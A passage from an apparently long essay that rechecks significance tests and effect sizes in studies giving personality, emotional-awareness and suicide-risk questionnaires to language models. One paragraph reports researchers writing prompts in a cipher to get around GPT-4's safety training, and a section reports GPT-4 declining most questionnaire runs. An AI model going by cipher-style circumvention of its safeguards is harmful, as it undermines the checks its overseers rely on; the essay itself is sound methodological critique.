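| | 10 runs | 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's test | **t = 1.05, p = 0.29** | t = 3.3, p = 0.001 |
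| Welch's test | t = 1.9, p = 0.09 | **t = 5.3, p = 0.0000003** |

Bold marks the results that the two-step procedure would report. The result would go from not significant to significant with either test alone, so most of the problem comes from the number of runs, though switching tests makes the change larger.

Using an F-test to decide whether to use Student's t-test is itself a problem. Student's test assumes that the ten shuffles vary as much as ten people would, and the procedure uses it here only because ten runs are too few for the F-test to rule that out. Failing to detect a difference in spread isn't evidence that the spreads are equal.

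With these figures, the procedure would use Student's test for 16 runs and give t = 1.3. At 17 runs, with the mean and SD unchanged, it would switch to Welch's test and give t = 2.4. The result would be significant at the 0.01 level from about 23 runs. Using Welch's test by default, as Delacre, Lakens and Leys advise, would remove the sudden jump, but t would still rise steadily as runs accumulate.

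The same procedure gives odd results across the five models. These are their extraversion scores, again with tests recalculated from the rounded figures:

| Model | Mean (run SD) | Gap in human SDs | Test used | t | Significant at 0.01? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 (0.5) | 0.33 | Student | 1.05 | No |
| Llama-2-7b | 3.6 (0.2) | 0.44 | Welch | 5.9 | Yes |
| ChatGPT | 3.7 (0.2) | 0.56 | Welch | 7.3 | Yes |
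| Llama-2-13b | 3.9 (0.4) | 0.78 | Student | 2.5 | No |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.0 (0.4) | 0.89 | Student | 2.8 | Yes |

Llama-2-13b is further from the human average than Llama-2-7b or ChatGPT, but only the two closer models differ significantly from that average. The largest gap in the table is text-davinci-003's, but its t is much smaller than ChatGPT's. Llama-2-7b and ChatGPT stand out because their scores barely changed when the questions were reordered. A small run SD reduces the standard error in Welch's test. It also makes the procedure choose Welch's test, which with ten runs and this norm happens when the run SD is below about 44% of the human SD.

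Llama-2-13b is almost exactly at that threshold. If its SD across runs had been slightly smaller, but still rounded to 0.4, the comparison would have used Welch's test and given a t above 5. The second decimal place of that SD could therefore determine whether the model counts as significantly more extraverted than people.

### As runs accumulate

The general rule follows from the denominator of Welch's test, √(s²/n + S²/N), where s is the run SD, n the number of runs, S the human SD and N the number of people. The first term is the model's part. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, and only the human part is left. In the limit,

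t = (m − h) / (S / √N) = z × √N

where m is the model's mean, h is the human mean and z is the gap in human SDs. For GPT-4's extraversion, t would be about 1.9 under Welch's test with 10 runs, 5.3 with 100 and 9.9 with 1,000, levelling off at about 11.6. The gap stays at 0.33 human SDs throughout.

The smallest gap that can become significant therefore depends on N, the size of the normative sample. With unlimited runs, any gap larger than about 2.58 / √N human SDs is significant at the 0.01 level. This threshold is 0.21 SDs for the 151 workers in Montreal, 0.07 for the Big Five sample and 0.02 for the 19,120 people who took the self-efficacy scale. A person 0.07 SDs above the mean in extraversion is at the 53rd percentile. Few people would call that person extraverted, but a researcher with enough runs could report that a model with the same score is significantly more extraverted than humans.

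A larger human sample gives a more precise average, which is good, but it also lets the test detect even smaller differences. The human part of the standard error covers only random variation in who was sampled. It doesn't account for the choice of population, such as using Tokyo students rather than Costa Rican ones, which moved the self-efficacy average by 13 points.

Very large t values arise in the same way elsewhere in research on language models. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of individual neurons in medical models, used Welch's test to compare the effects of interfering with two groups of neurons on 500 questions. Its smallest t was 6.25, with a p-value of about one in a billion. The paper attributes this to the main group of neurons being fixed rather than sampled, so the only variation in the test was between questions, divided by √500. PsychoBench also fixes the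 model and varies only the question order.

The problem is using the p-value to measure how different the model is from people. This is not a reason to do fewer runs. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common ways of evaluating AI systems. More runs would also have made GPT-4's neuroticism scores easier to interpret.

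The obvious fix is to report the gap in human SDs. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* does this with a norm of 603,322 people, averaging each model's scores over five runs in each of two languages. With a norm that large and unlimited runs, a gap of 0.003 human SDs would be significant in a t-test. The gap measured in human SDs stays about the same however many runs or people there are.

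### What the test can support

Huang and colleagues shuffled the questions independently for each run, so the ten runs are a fair sample of possible question orders. Their t-tests can therefore reasonably treat the runs as independent if the aim is to learn about a model's average score over all orders.

A significant result from Welch's test then supports roughly the claim that this version of the model, given this prompt at temperature 0, has an average score over random question orders that differs from the average in the population the normative sample represents. A developer could use such a result, for example, to check whether an update had moved a model's answers away from a chosen reference point.

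Some of PsychoBench's differences are also large. GPT-4 scored 4.7 on conscientiousness, compared with a human average of 3.5. That is 1.7 human SDs above the average, or about the 96th percentile, and t is 5.4 even with Student's test and ten runs. The number of runs therefore doesn't explain the gap. The open questions are about the norm and whether the answers mean what they would mean from a person.

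Huang and colleagues tried to answer the second of these by having ChatGPT play different roles. When it played an ordinary person, its self-efficacy score fell from 38.5 to 29.6, the human average. When it played a psychopath or a liar, its dark trait scores rose and it gave more unsafe answers on a separate safety test. These results are decent evidence that the scores reflect something about how ChatGPT responds under a given prompt. They don't establish that a score of 4.7 means the same thing for a model as for a young person in Fujian. They also make it harder to talk about ChatGPT's personality in general, since playing a psychopath lowered its agreeableness from 4.4 to 1.9.

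The paper's wording goes well beyond the narrow claim. One heading states that language models "generally exhibit more negative traits than human norms". The text underneath excludes GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, two of the five models, because they scored below the human average on all three dark traits. Of the other three models' nine dark trait scores, only six are significantly above the human average by the paper's own procedure. A random respondent would also exceed all three human averages.

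Huang and colleagues also report high scores on the Eysenck questionnaire's "Lying" scale, where GPT-4 scored 18.0 out of 21, about 2.5 human SDs above the average for men. They explain that the scale detects people who present themselves too favourably, and suggest that the models have a "hypocritical" disposition. In a person, a score that high would be a reason to distrust the other answers, including those indicating high conscientiousness, but the paper still reports the other results as traits.

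Huang and colleagues also claim to reach GPT-4's "true thoughts" by writing the prompts in a simple cipher, a way around safety training. GPT-4's scores then moved closer to the human averages, with agreeableness falling from 4.8 to 3.9 and conscientiousness from 4.7 to 3.9, which they describe as a closer similarity to human behaviour. But GPT-4 may simply have had more trouble reading the statements. That would pull its scores towards the midpoint of 3, and so towards the human averages, which are all between 3.2 and 3.9 on this questionnaire. On the job interest questionnaire, the ciphered prompts produced scores between 3.2 and 3.5 for all eight broad areas, which fits a respondent who isn't distinguishing much between the questions.

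### Later versions of the method

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared how 199 people and 210 runs each of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated a fictional person. The researchers had planned to use t-tests, but the scores, especially Claude's, were so far from a bell curve that they made rank-based tests their main analysis and reported the t-tests alongside. Rank-based tests handle such data better, but their p-values, like those of t-tests, shrink as runs are added whenever there is any consistent difference.

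Like PsychoBench, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in healthcare decisions, has only published means, SDs and sample sizes for its human data. It uses Welch's test without a preliminary F-test and reports effect sizes so that readers don't mistake a significant difference for a large one. Because each model often repeated the same answer, the human comparisons count each configuration, rather than each trial, as one observation, so more runs of the same configuration don't increase n.

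## Very small samples in tests of ChatGPT's emotional awareness and GPT-4's depression

With enough runs, almost any gap would be significant in PsychoBench's t-tests. But if a study gives a model a questionnaire only once, there is no SD across runs, so nobody can tell how far the next score might have been from the first. Researchers can still compare the single score with the spread between people, as Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2023) did with an early version of ChatGPT in *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations*.

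### One score against 750 people

The test of ChatGPT's emotional awareness used the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, which describes twenty emotional situations, such as a boss telling the respondent that their work was excellent. Respondents write how they and the other person would feel, and raters score the emotion words. Under the scoring rules in Lane and Smith's *Levels of Emotional Awareness* (2021), a bodily sensation such as "sleepy" earns 1 point, a vague feeling such as "good" earns 2, a specific emotion such as "happy" earns 3, and two or more specific emotions earn 4. An answer that earns 4 for both characters and distinguishes between them gets 5 in total, so the maximum over twenty situations is 100.

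In January 2023, ChatGPT scored 85. The norm came from a French study of 750 people aged 17 to 84, in which the 244 men averaged 56.21 with an SD of 9.70 and the 506 women averaged 58.94 with an SD of 9.16. Against the men,

z = (85 − 56.21) / 9.70 = 2.97

The paper prints 2.96, with p = 0.003, and 2.84 against the women.

Elyoseph and colleagues call this a one-sample z-test. Such a test normally divides by a standard error, but with a single score that is just the human SD, so the test statistic is the ordinary z-score. It measures how rare ChatGPT's score would be for a person. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one man in 670 and one woman in 450 would score above 85, which means one or two of the 750 people in the norm. (These figures are not in the paper, and neither are the other recalculations below, which use its rounded numbers.)

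That is a sensible question, and 85 would be an exceptional score for a person. Unlike the t values in PsychoBench, it also doesn't grow with the size of the norm.

The paper's abstract slightly overstates its results. It reports significantly higher performance on all the scales in January, but ChatGPT's separate scores for the main character (72 out of 80) and the other character (68 out of 80) did not differ significantly from the women's at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.065 and 0.063).

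### If the norm came from ten people

The z-score treats the human mean and SD as known exactly. With 244 men that does little harm, but some norms come from much smaller groups. Neuropsychologists face this problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy volunteers, and since 1998 many have used a test that Crawford and Howell popularised:

t = (x − M) / (S × √((n + 1)/n)), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

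Here x is the single score, M and S are the mean and SD of the norm sample, and n is the number of people in it. The square root comes from adding two variances. A new person's score varies around the population mean with variance S², and the sample mean varies around it with variance S²/n, for a total of S² × (n + 1)/n.

The *singcar vignette*, a guide to software for single-case comparisons, explains that the one-tailed p-value estimates the share of the population that would score more extremely than the case. In its example, a patient with damage to a visual area of the brain was less susceptible than most of 28 healthy volunteers to an illusion that makes small objects feel heavier. The test gives t = −1.72, so about 4.8% of healthy people should be even less susceptible. But with only 28 volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 1% to 12%.

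The correction is tiny when comparing ChatGPT's score of 85 with the 244 French men. The square root is 1.002, t is 2.96 with 243 degrees of freedom, and about 0.17% of men should score higher. If the same mean and SD had come from ten men, the square root would be 1.049 and t would fall only to 2.83. But with 9 degrees of freedom, the expected share of men above 85 would rise to 1%, about six times as many, because ten people give a poor estimate of the SD.

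A larger norm sample gives better estimates of M and S, but S stays about the same. To differ significantly from the norm at the 0.05 level, a case must be about 2.4 SDs from the mean with a norm sample of ten people, and about 1.96 SDs with a sample of a million.

### January's 85 and February's 98

On 15 February, after an update to ChatGPT, Elyoseph and colleagues repeated the test and got 98. They concluded that its performance had "significantly improved". Their table shows an improvement of 13 points, or 1.34 standard deviations of the men's scores, but no test of the difference between the two dates. Each score is significantly above the human average, which doesn't establish that they differ significantly from each other.

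Testing the change requires knowing how much ChatGPT's total varies between runs when nothing has changed, which can't be estimated from one run per date. For people, Lane and Smith report a retest correlation of 0.80 over four weeks. With the French men's SD of 9.70, this gives a standard error of measurement of roughly 9.70 × √(1 − 0.80) = 4.3 points, and an SD of 6.1 points for the difference between two sittings. A 13-point change is about 2.1 times that SD, so it would be unusual for a person. ChatGPT's own variation could be larger or smaller.

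Pure chance is a somewhat strained explanation, because each situation had its own fresh chat, so random variation in the twenty answers would partly cancel out. Even if each answer's score had an SD of a full point, which is a lot on a five-point scale, the total would have an SD of only √20 = 4.5 and the difference between dates an SD of 6.3. ChatGPT probably did change, then, but this argument relies on a guess about how much the scores vary, which a few more runs in January would have measured.

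On 20 February the researchers ran the February version once more and got 96. This is the only true repeat in the study, and it suggests that the 98 was not a fluke. It also allows a crude test of the change, with the January score as the single case and the two February runs as the norm sample. Their mean is 97 and their SD is 1.41, so

t = (85 − 97) / (1.41 × √(3/2)) = −6.9, with 1 degree of freedom

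The p-value is 0.09. The two February scores are 2 points apart and January's is 12 points below their mean, but with one degree of freedom the gap would have to be 22 points to reach the 0.05 level. Three more February runs with the same mean and SD would have brought p down to 0.0015, but the test would still have relied on February's SD between runs as a stand-in for January's. Scores near 100 have little room to vary upwards, so the January version may well have been less consistent.

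If the model did improve, the scores don't show why. The researchers suggest a software update, more computing resources per answer or feedback from users. They wrote five new situations to check that ChatGPT hadn't memorised the original ones. It scored 24 out of 25 on these, which is decent evidence that it hadn't. They also say that the new situations showed the improvement, but ChatGPT hadn't answered them in January, so there is no earlier score to compare with the 24.

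### A different task for the model

French participants described their own feelings and another person's. Elyoseph and colleagues held that ChatGPT has no emotions of its own to report, so they replaced "you" with "human" and had it describe two other people. This was a reasonable adaptation, but it removed awareness of one's own emotions from a test partly designed to measure it. The French men averaged 49.24 for themselves and 46.03 for the other person, and the women 53.94 and 48.73. People's scores therefore depend on whose feelings they describe, and nobody knows what the same 750 people would have scored on the version ChatGPT took. (ChatGPT also answered in English, although the paper cites evidence that English speakers score about the same as the French.)

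The scoring may also favour chatbots in how it treats effort and length. Respondents don't know how raters will score them, and Lane and Smith describe the result as typical performance, meaning what people do without being pushed. People score higher when researchers give them an incentive to try their hardest. Some studies also find that longer answers earn higher scores, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.71, though others find no link. In February, ChatGPT's answer about the boss's praise listed pride, validation, relief, motivation and confidence for the worker alone, while a person answering twenty such questions by hand might write only "proud".

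The standard scoring doesn't consider whether the emotions fit the situation, so the researchers had two licensed psychologists rate the fit of ChatGPT's answers. The ratings averaged 9.76 out of 10. This is good evidence that the answers made sense, but it can't support a comparison with people, because the psychologists rated no human answers.

By February 2023, scores on the scale were also close to its maximum of 100. Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, later gave it once each to GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and both scored 97. They also gave each model two attempts at naming the mental state shown in 36 photographs of eyes. GPT-4 got 26 and 27 right, about the human average, while Bard got 10 and 12, compared with the 9 expected from guessing. Part of that gap may come from how the two systems processed images. The emotional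 awareness scale can't rank the models, because they all score between 96 and 98. It also can't show much about how far they are above people, since even a perfect 100 is only 4.5 SDs above the French men's average. If men's scores followed a bell curve, roughly one man in 100,000 would score above 98, but a sample of 244 is too small to confirm that.

### Three identical ratings and a t of 6.89

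Two months after the first emotional awareness study, Elyoseph and Levkovich (2023) made a similar comparison with a different test in *Beyond human expertise*. They gave ChatGPT four versions of a description of a fictional patient, Jane, varying how much she felt like a burden and how isolated she was. ChatGPT rated her suicide risk and related qualities from 1 to 7. The researchers did this three times and used two-sample t-tests to compare the averages with ratings by 379 mental health professionals in Israel.

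For the mildest version, the professionals rated the risk of a suicide attempt at 2.27 on average, with an SD of 1.03. ChatGPT's rating was 1.50 all three times, so the SD across its runs was 0. For this comparison, the paper reports t = 6.89 (p < 0.001) and places ChatGPT at the 22nd percentile of the professionals.

Both figures are correct, but they describe different things. With a run SD of 0, the model's part of Welch's standard error disappears and only the uncertainty in the professionals' average remains:

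t = (2.27 − 1.50) / (1.03 / √85) = 6.89

The formula gives the published figure with 85 professionals instead of 379. That makes sense, because Levi-Belz and Gamliel collected the human ratings for *The effect of perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness on therapists' assessment* (2015) in an experiment that varied the description, so only about a quarter of the professionals rated each version. Crawford and Howell's test on the same numbers gives t = 0.74 and p = 0.46. ChatGPT's average rating almost certainly differed from the professionals' average, but a professional who gave the same rating would not have been unusual.

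A run SD of 0 can also make a smaller difference significant when a larger one is not, as small run SDs did in PsychoBench. In one version, ChatGPT rated Jane's resilience at 3.33, the 19th percentile of the professionals, and the difference was not significant. In another, it gave 3.00, the 35th percentile, and the difference was significant with p below 0.001. The second rating was closer to the professionals' average but identical in all three runs. Three identical ratings on a seven-point scale are weak evidence that a fourth would match, but using an SD of 0 in the test assumes that the model never varies.

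The paper's main emphasis is that ChatGPT underestimated the risk most in the severest case, but the average it reports for ChatGPT there is probably a misprint. The table gives 2.70, which can't be the average of six whole-number ratings (two questions in each of three runs). An average of 2.17 is possible, and it reproduces both the published t of 6.36 and the published 5th percentile. The SD of 0.47 fits run averages of 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 if one divides by the number of runs. The usual formula for a sample divides by one less and gives 0.58. With hundreds of observations, the two formulas would give almost the same SD.

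In their follow-up, *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4*, Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023) relied mainly on z-scores. GPT-4's ratings of attempt risk differed from the professionals' by an average of 0.17 SDs, ignoring direction, while an updated GPT-3.5's were 0.83 SDs too low. These figures are much easier to interpret than a t of 6.89. But they again come from only three runs per version of the description, and GPT-4's ratings of one version had an SD of 1.5, more than the professionals' 1.3.

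### GPT-4 refuses the questionnaire

Barua and colleagues, whose results for GPT-4's dark traits are described earlier, aimed for five completed runs of each questionnaire at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, with up to 50 attempts at each temperature. The limit mattered because GPT-4 often declined to answer, saying, for example, that as an AI it had no feelings and couldn't provide the data.

On the HEXACO inventory, which measures six personality traits with 100 statements, GPT-4 completed one run at temperature 0, five at 0.5 and two at 1. If the researchers used all 50 attempts at each temperature, it completed 8 of 150, or about 5%. GPT-4 therefore usually produced no scores, and the paper's personality profile describes only the few runs that did.

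Whether leaving out refused runs biases the profile depends on what the profile is meant to describe. When a person skips a questionnaire, statisticians treat the answers as missing, because the person presumably has a level of honesty or anxiety that the answers would have reflected. If the people who skip it differ from those who don't, the average of the remaining answers is biased. It's not obvious that a refused run has a hidden score of this kind. The completed runs are a fair, though very small, sample of what GPT-4 answers when it answers. But if the aim is to describe GPT-4's personality in general, as the paper's title suggests, leaving out 95% of the attempts needs a justification. At temperature 1, the two completed runs averaged 4.50 out of 5 for honesty and humility. If the other 48 attempts did have hidden scores, the average over all 50 could be anywhere from 1.14 to 4.98.

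The completed runs could also be systematically unusual. When GPT-4 begins with a rating instead of a disclaimer, it has already treated the statements as applicable to itself, and in a single prompt that could affect the other 99 ratings. At temperature 0, the one success in 50 attempts presumably came from a small hardware effect when answering and refusing were almost equally likely.

Later studies differ on whether missing answers follow a pattern. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) had language models fill in a questionnaire about how students manage their own learning, and between 14% and 35% of the answers were missing, depending on the model. It judged them to be missing completely at random, which means that the gaps have no systematic cause and that analysing only the complete cases gives unbiased results. It based this largely on where the gaps fall in the data, which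 can't show whether the missing answers would have been different. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), the gaps clearly depended on the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to answer in most of the conditions about fracking, while Claude 3 Haiku had its gaps in different conditions. A comparison between two models or two conditions could then partly reflect which questions each model answered.

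Refusals can also affect which questionnaires a study includes. Barua and colleagues chose tests partly by whether GPT-4 would give usable answers to a simple prompt, so they probably left out the tests it refused most consistently.

### Intervals from five runs and from two

On the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, GPT-4 averaged 2.4 at temperature 0, 4.4 at 0.5 and 11.8 at 1. The scores at temperature 1 had an SD of 23.08 and included a 53, which would count as extreme depression in a person, so the averages are weak evidence that the model becomes more depressed as the temperature rises.

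The 95% confidence interval for the mean of five runs is

11.8 ± 2.776 × 23.08 / √5 = 11.8 ± 28.7

or about −17 to 40. The multiplier is 2.776 instead of the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the SD. A negative score is impossible, so the interval can't be taken literally. The formula assumes scores that roughly follow a bell curve, and these don't. The published mean and SD leave only two possibilities for the other four scores, 0, 1, 1 and 4 or 0, 0, 3 and 3, assuming all five runs gave whole-number totals. Either way they average 1.5, which is lower than at the other temperatures. The apparent rise with temperature comes entirely from one run.

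An average is therefore the wrong summary, and it would be more useful to know how often GPT-4 produces a score like 53. It did so in one run of five, or 20%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, so such scores could be very rare or normal for the model. With 20 such scores in 100 runs, the interval would be 13% to 29%.

Barua and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's score of 53 may mirror training texts that reflected depression. A run in which GPT-4 read the answer options in reverse order could give the same total, because answers that should add up to 10 would then add up to 53. The item-by-item answers might help distinguish between these explanations, but more total scores would not.

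The honesty-humility results show how quickly the intervals widen as runs disappear:

| Temperature | Completed runs | Mean (run SD) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4.69 | Cannot be calculated |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.30 (0.11) | 4.16 to 4.44 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.50 (0.44) | 0.55 to 8.45 |

The scale only goes from 1 to 5, so the last interval is almost twice as wide as the scale itself. The two scores were about 4.19 and 4.81, which doesn't look like much disagreement. The trouble is that two runs provide a single difference from which to estimate the SD, and that difference could easily be small by luck. The multiplier for two runs is 12.7 to allow for this. In general, the interval extends this far on either side of the mean:

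| Completed runs | Distance in run SDs |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 0.4 |

Going from two runs to five narrows the interval far more than going from ten to thirty. With only two runs, the width of the interval also depends heavily on luck. Conscientiousness at temperature 1 has the same mean as honesty-humility, 4.50, and also comes from two runs, but those two happened to be close together (an SD of 0.08), so its interval is only 3.78 to 5.22. With five runs at the lower temperature, the SD for conscientiousness was 0.24, three times as large. Because an SD from two runs is a very poor estimate of the true spread, the paper's observation that the HEXACO scores did not clearly vary more at higher temperatures carries little weight.

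The HEXACO data still support some conclusions despite these wide intervals. The paper puts typical human averages at about 3 to 3.5, and all eight completed runs scored above 4 on honesty-humility, so GPT-4's answers were more honest and humble than a typical person's when it answered at all. The paper gives no human SD for the inventory, so it is harder to say how unusual such scores would be for a person.

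More runs would show how much the completed scores vary and how often a result like 53 occurs. If only one attempt in 50 succeeds at temperature 0, 30 completed runs would take about 1,500 attempts, and the resulting narrow interval would still describe only the 2% of attempts in which GPT-4 answered. A prompt that discouraged refusals would require fewer attempts, but the scores would belong to a different prompt. More runs of the emotional awareness scale would likewise give a better average for ChatGPT, but they wouldn't resolve the problems of the changed instructions and the ceiling at 100.

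## Personality scores that barely vary between runs

Some studies have many runs but almost no variation between them. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, 2024) gave two personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, collecting 401 runs from each. On one scale, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer to every statement in all 401 runs. The models are out of date, but their scores show what happens to effect sizes and significance tests when answers hardly vary.

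The HEXACO-60 measures six traits with ten statements each, rated from 1 to 5. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 statements, such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt", rated from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). Each run used a single prompt containing both questionnaires and a random temperature between 0 and 1.

Peereboom and colleagues also recruited their own normative sample instead of using a published norm. The 365 participants came from a UK panel chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and they read the same instructions as the models. This avoids several of the problems with PsychoBench's norms.

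The comparison used rank-based tests, which check whether one group tends to score higher than the other. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 3.19 on emotionality, with a run SD of 0.12, and people averaged 3.28, with a human SD of 0.66. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level, but it is only 0.14 human SDs, so a person with GPT-4-Turbo's average score would be at about the 45th percentile. (These recalculations and those below are not in the papers and use rounded figures.) If people's scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person would outscore a randomly chosen run about 55% of the time. With hundreds of runs and people, a rank test can detect a difference this small.

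### Which standard deviation to divide by

GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.46 on honesty-humility and people averaged 3.58, a gap of 0.88 points. GPT-4's gap was 1.05. The effect size depends on which SD one divides by:

| Divide the gap by | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human SD (0.65) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Run SD (0.14 and 0.34) | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Pooled SD (0.46 and 0.51) | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Only the human SD shows how a model's score compares with people's. GPT-4-Turbo's honesty-humility score is 1.4 human SDs above the human mean, so a person with that score would be at about the 91st percentile, which is high but not extraordinary.

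Dividing the gap by the run SD compares it with how much the model's own scores vary. An effect size of 6.3 means a run would almost never score as low as the human average. This effect size therefore makes a consistent model look further from people than it is. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-4-Turbo, but its effect size is half as large because its scores varied more.

The pooled SD is a weighted average of the variation among people and the variation between runs, and the weights depend on the number of runs. Cohen's d therefore changes with the sample size here, which it isn't supposed to do. With GPT-4-Turbo's figures and 365 people, five runs would give an effect size of 1.4, 401 runs give 1.9 and 10,000 runs would give 4.8.

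The same problem affects a comparison of newer models. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) had six models rate a fictional job candidate on the longer HEXACO-100, changing only the candidate's sex. Claude Opus 4.5, prompted in Korean, rated women 0.41 points higher than men on emotionality, which the paper reports as d = 2.04. Korean women and men differ by d = 0.41 when they rate themselves, so the paper describes the model's stereotyping as five times the local baseline.

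But the model's 2.04 is its gap divided by run SDs of about 0.20, whereas the human 0.41 uses the spread between people. If Korean adults vary about as much as the British sample above, the model's gap is roughly 0.6 human SDs, or one and a half times the Korean difference. It would be five times as large only if the human SD were also about 0.20. Choi and colleagues checked other ways of calculating d, but those also used the spread between runs. They also caution that rating a stranger and rating oneself measure different things.

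### Averages that no run produced

GPT-3.5-Turbo had the opposite problem on the dark scale, where its scores varied a great deal between runs:

| Subscale | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful psychopathy | 1.92 (0.81) | 1.68 (1.66) | Model lower |
| Grandiose entitlement | 1.70 (0.82) | 1.69 (1.67) | Model lower |
| Sadistic cruelty | 1.15 (0.36) | 1.68 (1.66) | Model higher |
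| Entitlement rage | 1.68 (0.79) | 1.70 (1.67) | Model higher |

The model's four averages are almost identical, as are its SDs. The SDs are also nearly as large as they can be. For scores between 1 and 6 with a mean of 1.68, the largest possible SD is

√((1.68 − 1) × (6 − 1.68)) = 1.71

and it occurs only if every score is either 1 or 6. Peereboom and colleagues don't describe individual runs, but with an SD of 1.66, nearly all of them must have scored close to one end or the other. About 13%, or roughly 50 of the 399 usable runs, gave almost the darkest possible answer throughout, and the rest gave almost the mildest. No run was anywhere near the average of 1.68.

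The model's average is the same on every subscale, so whether it appears above or below people depends on the human average. All four differences are significant at the 0.001 level, including those of 0.01 and 0.02 points. Differences this small can be significant because a rank test compares the order of individual scores, and most of the runs scored below most people. On entitlement rage, a rank test would almost certainly show that the model tends to score lower than people, but the paper calls the model's score significantly higher, probably because its average is 0.02 points higher.

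People who score high on dark traits tend to score low on honesty-humility, but in GPT-3.5-Turbo's runs the correlation was about +0.4 for all four subscales. If the runs fall into two groups as described, those with the darkest answers scored about 0.4 points higher on honesty-humility than the rest. This looks more like a tendency to keep choosing answers at one end of the response scale than like sadism. Peereboom and colleagues similarly warn that someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that the model was unsafe.

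GPT-4-Turbo scored exactly 1 on sadistic cruelty in every run. A Welch test could still compare this score with the human average, as with ChatGPT's three identical ratings of suicide risk, although the paper says that an SD of zero makes a comparison impossible. The test would give t = 8.0, but this wouldn't be very informative, because 1 is the lowest possible score and the human average can equal it only if everyone scores 1.

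### Do runs behave like different people?

Peereboom and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the questionnaires measure the same traits in models as in people. They used factor analysis to look for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. Sociable people, for example, tend to agree with several extraversion statements. If the HEXACO-60 works as intended, its items should fall into six such groups.

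The human answers fitted this structure only moderately well, but a more open-ended analysis still grouped most items sensibly. The models' answers did not:

- GPT-4-Turbo gave identical answers to some items in every run, which made the analysis impossible.
- For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the expected structure produced correlations between traits above 1, which can't happen.
- For GPT-4, the calculation never reached a solution.

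When the researchers used software to group the items without preset categories, the largest group for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. The models' answers apparently depended more on how a statement was keyed than on the trait it measured. Collecting another 401 responses at each of ten fixed temperatures didn't produce a sensible structure either.

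Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't measure the same traits in these models, and that the traits may not exist in them. The results support the first claim better than the second. The analysis treats each run as a different member of a population. If a model is more like one individual, its runs differ only by noise, and there is no reason to expect that noise to form six groups, which might not appear in the answers of one person who took the test 401 times either.

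The paper acknowledges this, but argues that dark traits should still correlate negatively with honesty-humility. That isn't guaranteed, because correlations across people need not hold within one person. For example, faster typists may make fewer mistakes than slower ones, even though each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

The study therefore gives good evidence that runs of these models don't vary in the way people do. Comparisons of the models' average scores still lack the measurement invariance they would need.

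### One rating out of 840

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, people and models learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. They then rated a fictional person who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The score is the average of four ratings from 1 to 7 (fair, just, accurate and intelligent), and the study compared it with the midpoint of 4:

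| Respondents | Mean (SD) | Distance below 4, in their own SDs | Distance below 4, in human SDs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 199 people | 2.28 (1.41) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 210 runs of GPT-4o | 1.81 (0.33) | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 210 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 (0.02) | Omitted | 2.1 |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the paper reports t = 2,519 but leaves out Cohen's d as uninformative. It would have been about 174.

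The t value shows how little the ratings varied. It is exactly what one gets if 209 runs rated the fictional person 1 on everything and the other run gave a single 2, so that one rating out of 840 accounts for the whole SD. If a second run had also given one 2, t would have fallen to about 1,785. If no run had, the SD would have been zero and t undefined. In all three cases, all or nearly all of the ratings would be the harshest the scale allowed.

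### The "correct answer" effect

Too little variation can also prevent a planned analysis. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) repeated fourteen psychology studies with text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, using about 1,000 runs per study at temperature 1. They couldn't analyse six of the studies as planned because at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question. They call this the "correct answer" effect because the model responded as if questions of taste or morality had one right answer.

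For example, participants in one study choose between kissing their favourite film star and receiving $50. In a large human replication, 51% chose the kiss. All 520 runs produced that answer, as did all 520 runs in another condition, which offered only a 1% chance of either prize. The study was meant to test whether the odds change people's preferences, but the planned test doesn't work when every answer is the same.

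Uniform answers can also inflate effect sizes in results that researchers can analyse. People tend to see an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more. The effect size was 0.78 for people and 9.25 for the model, a difference Park and colleagues attribute to the model's much more uniform answers.

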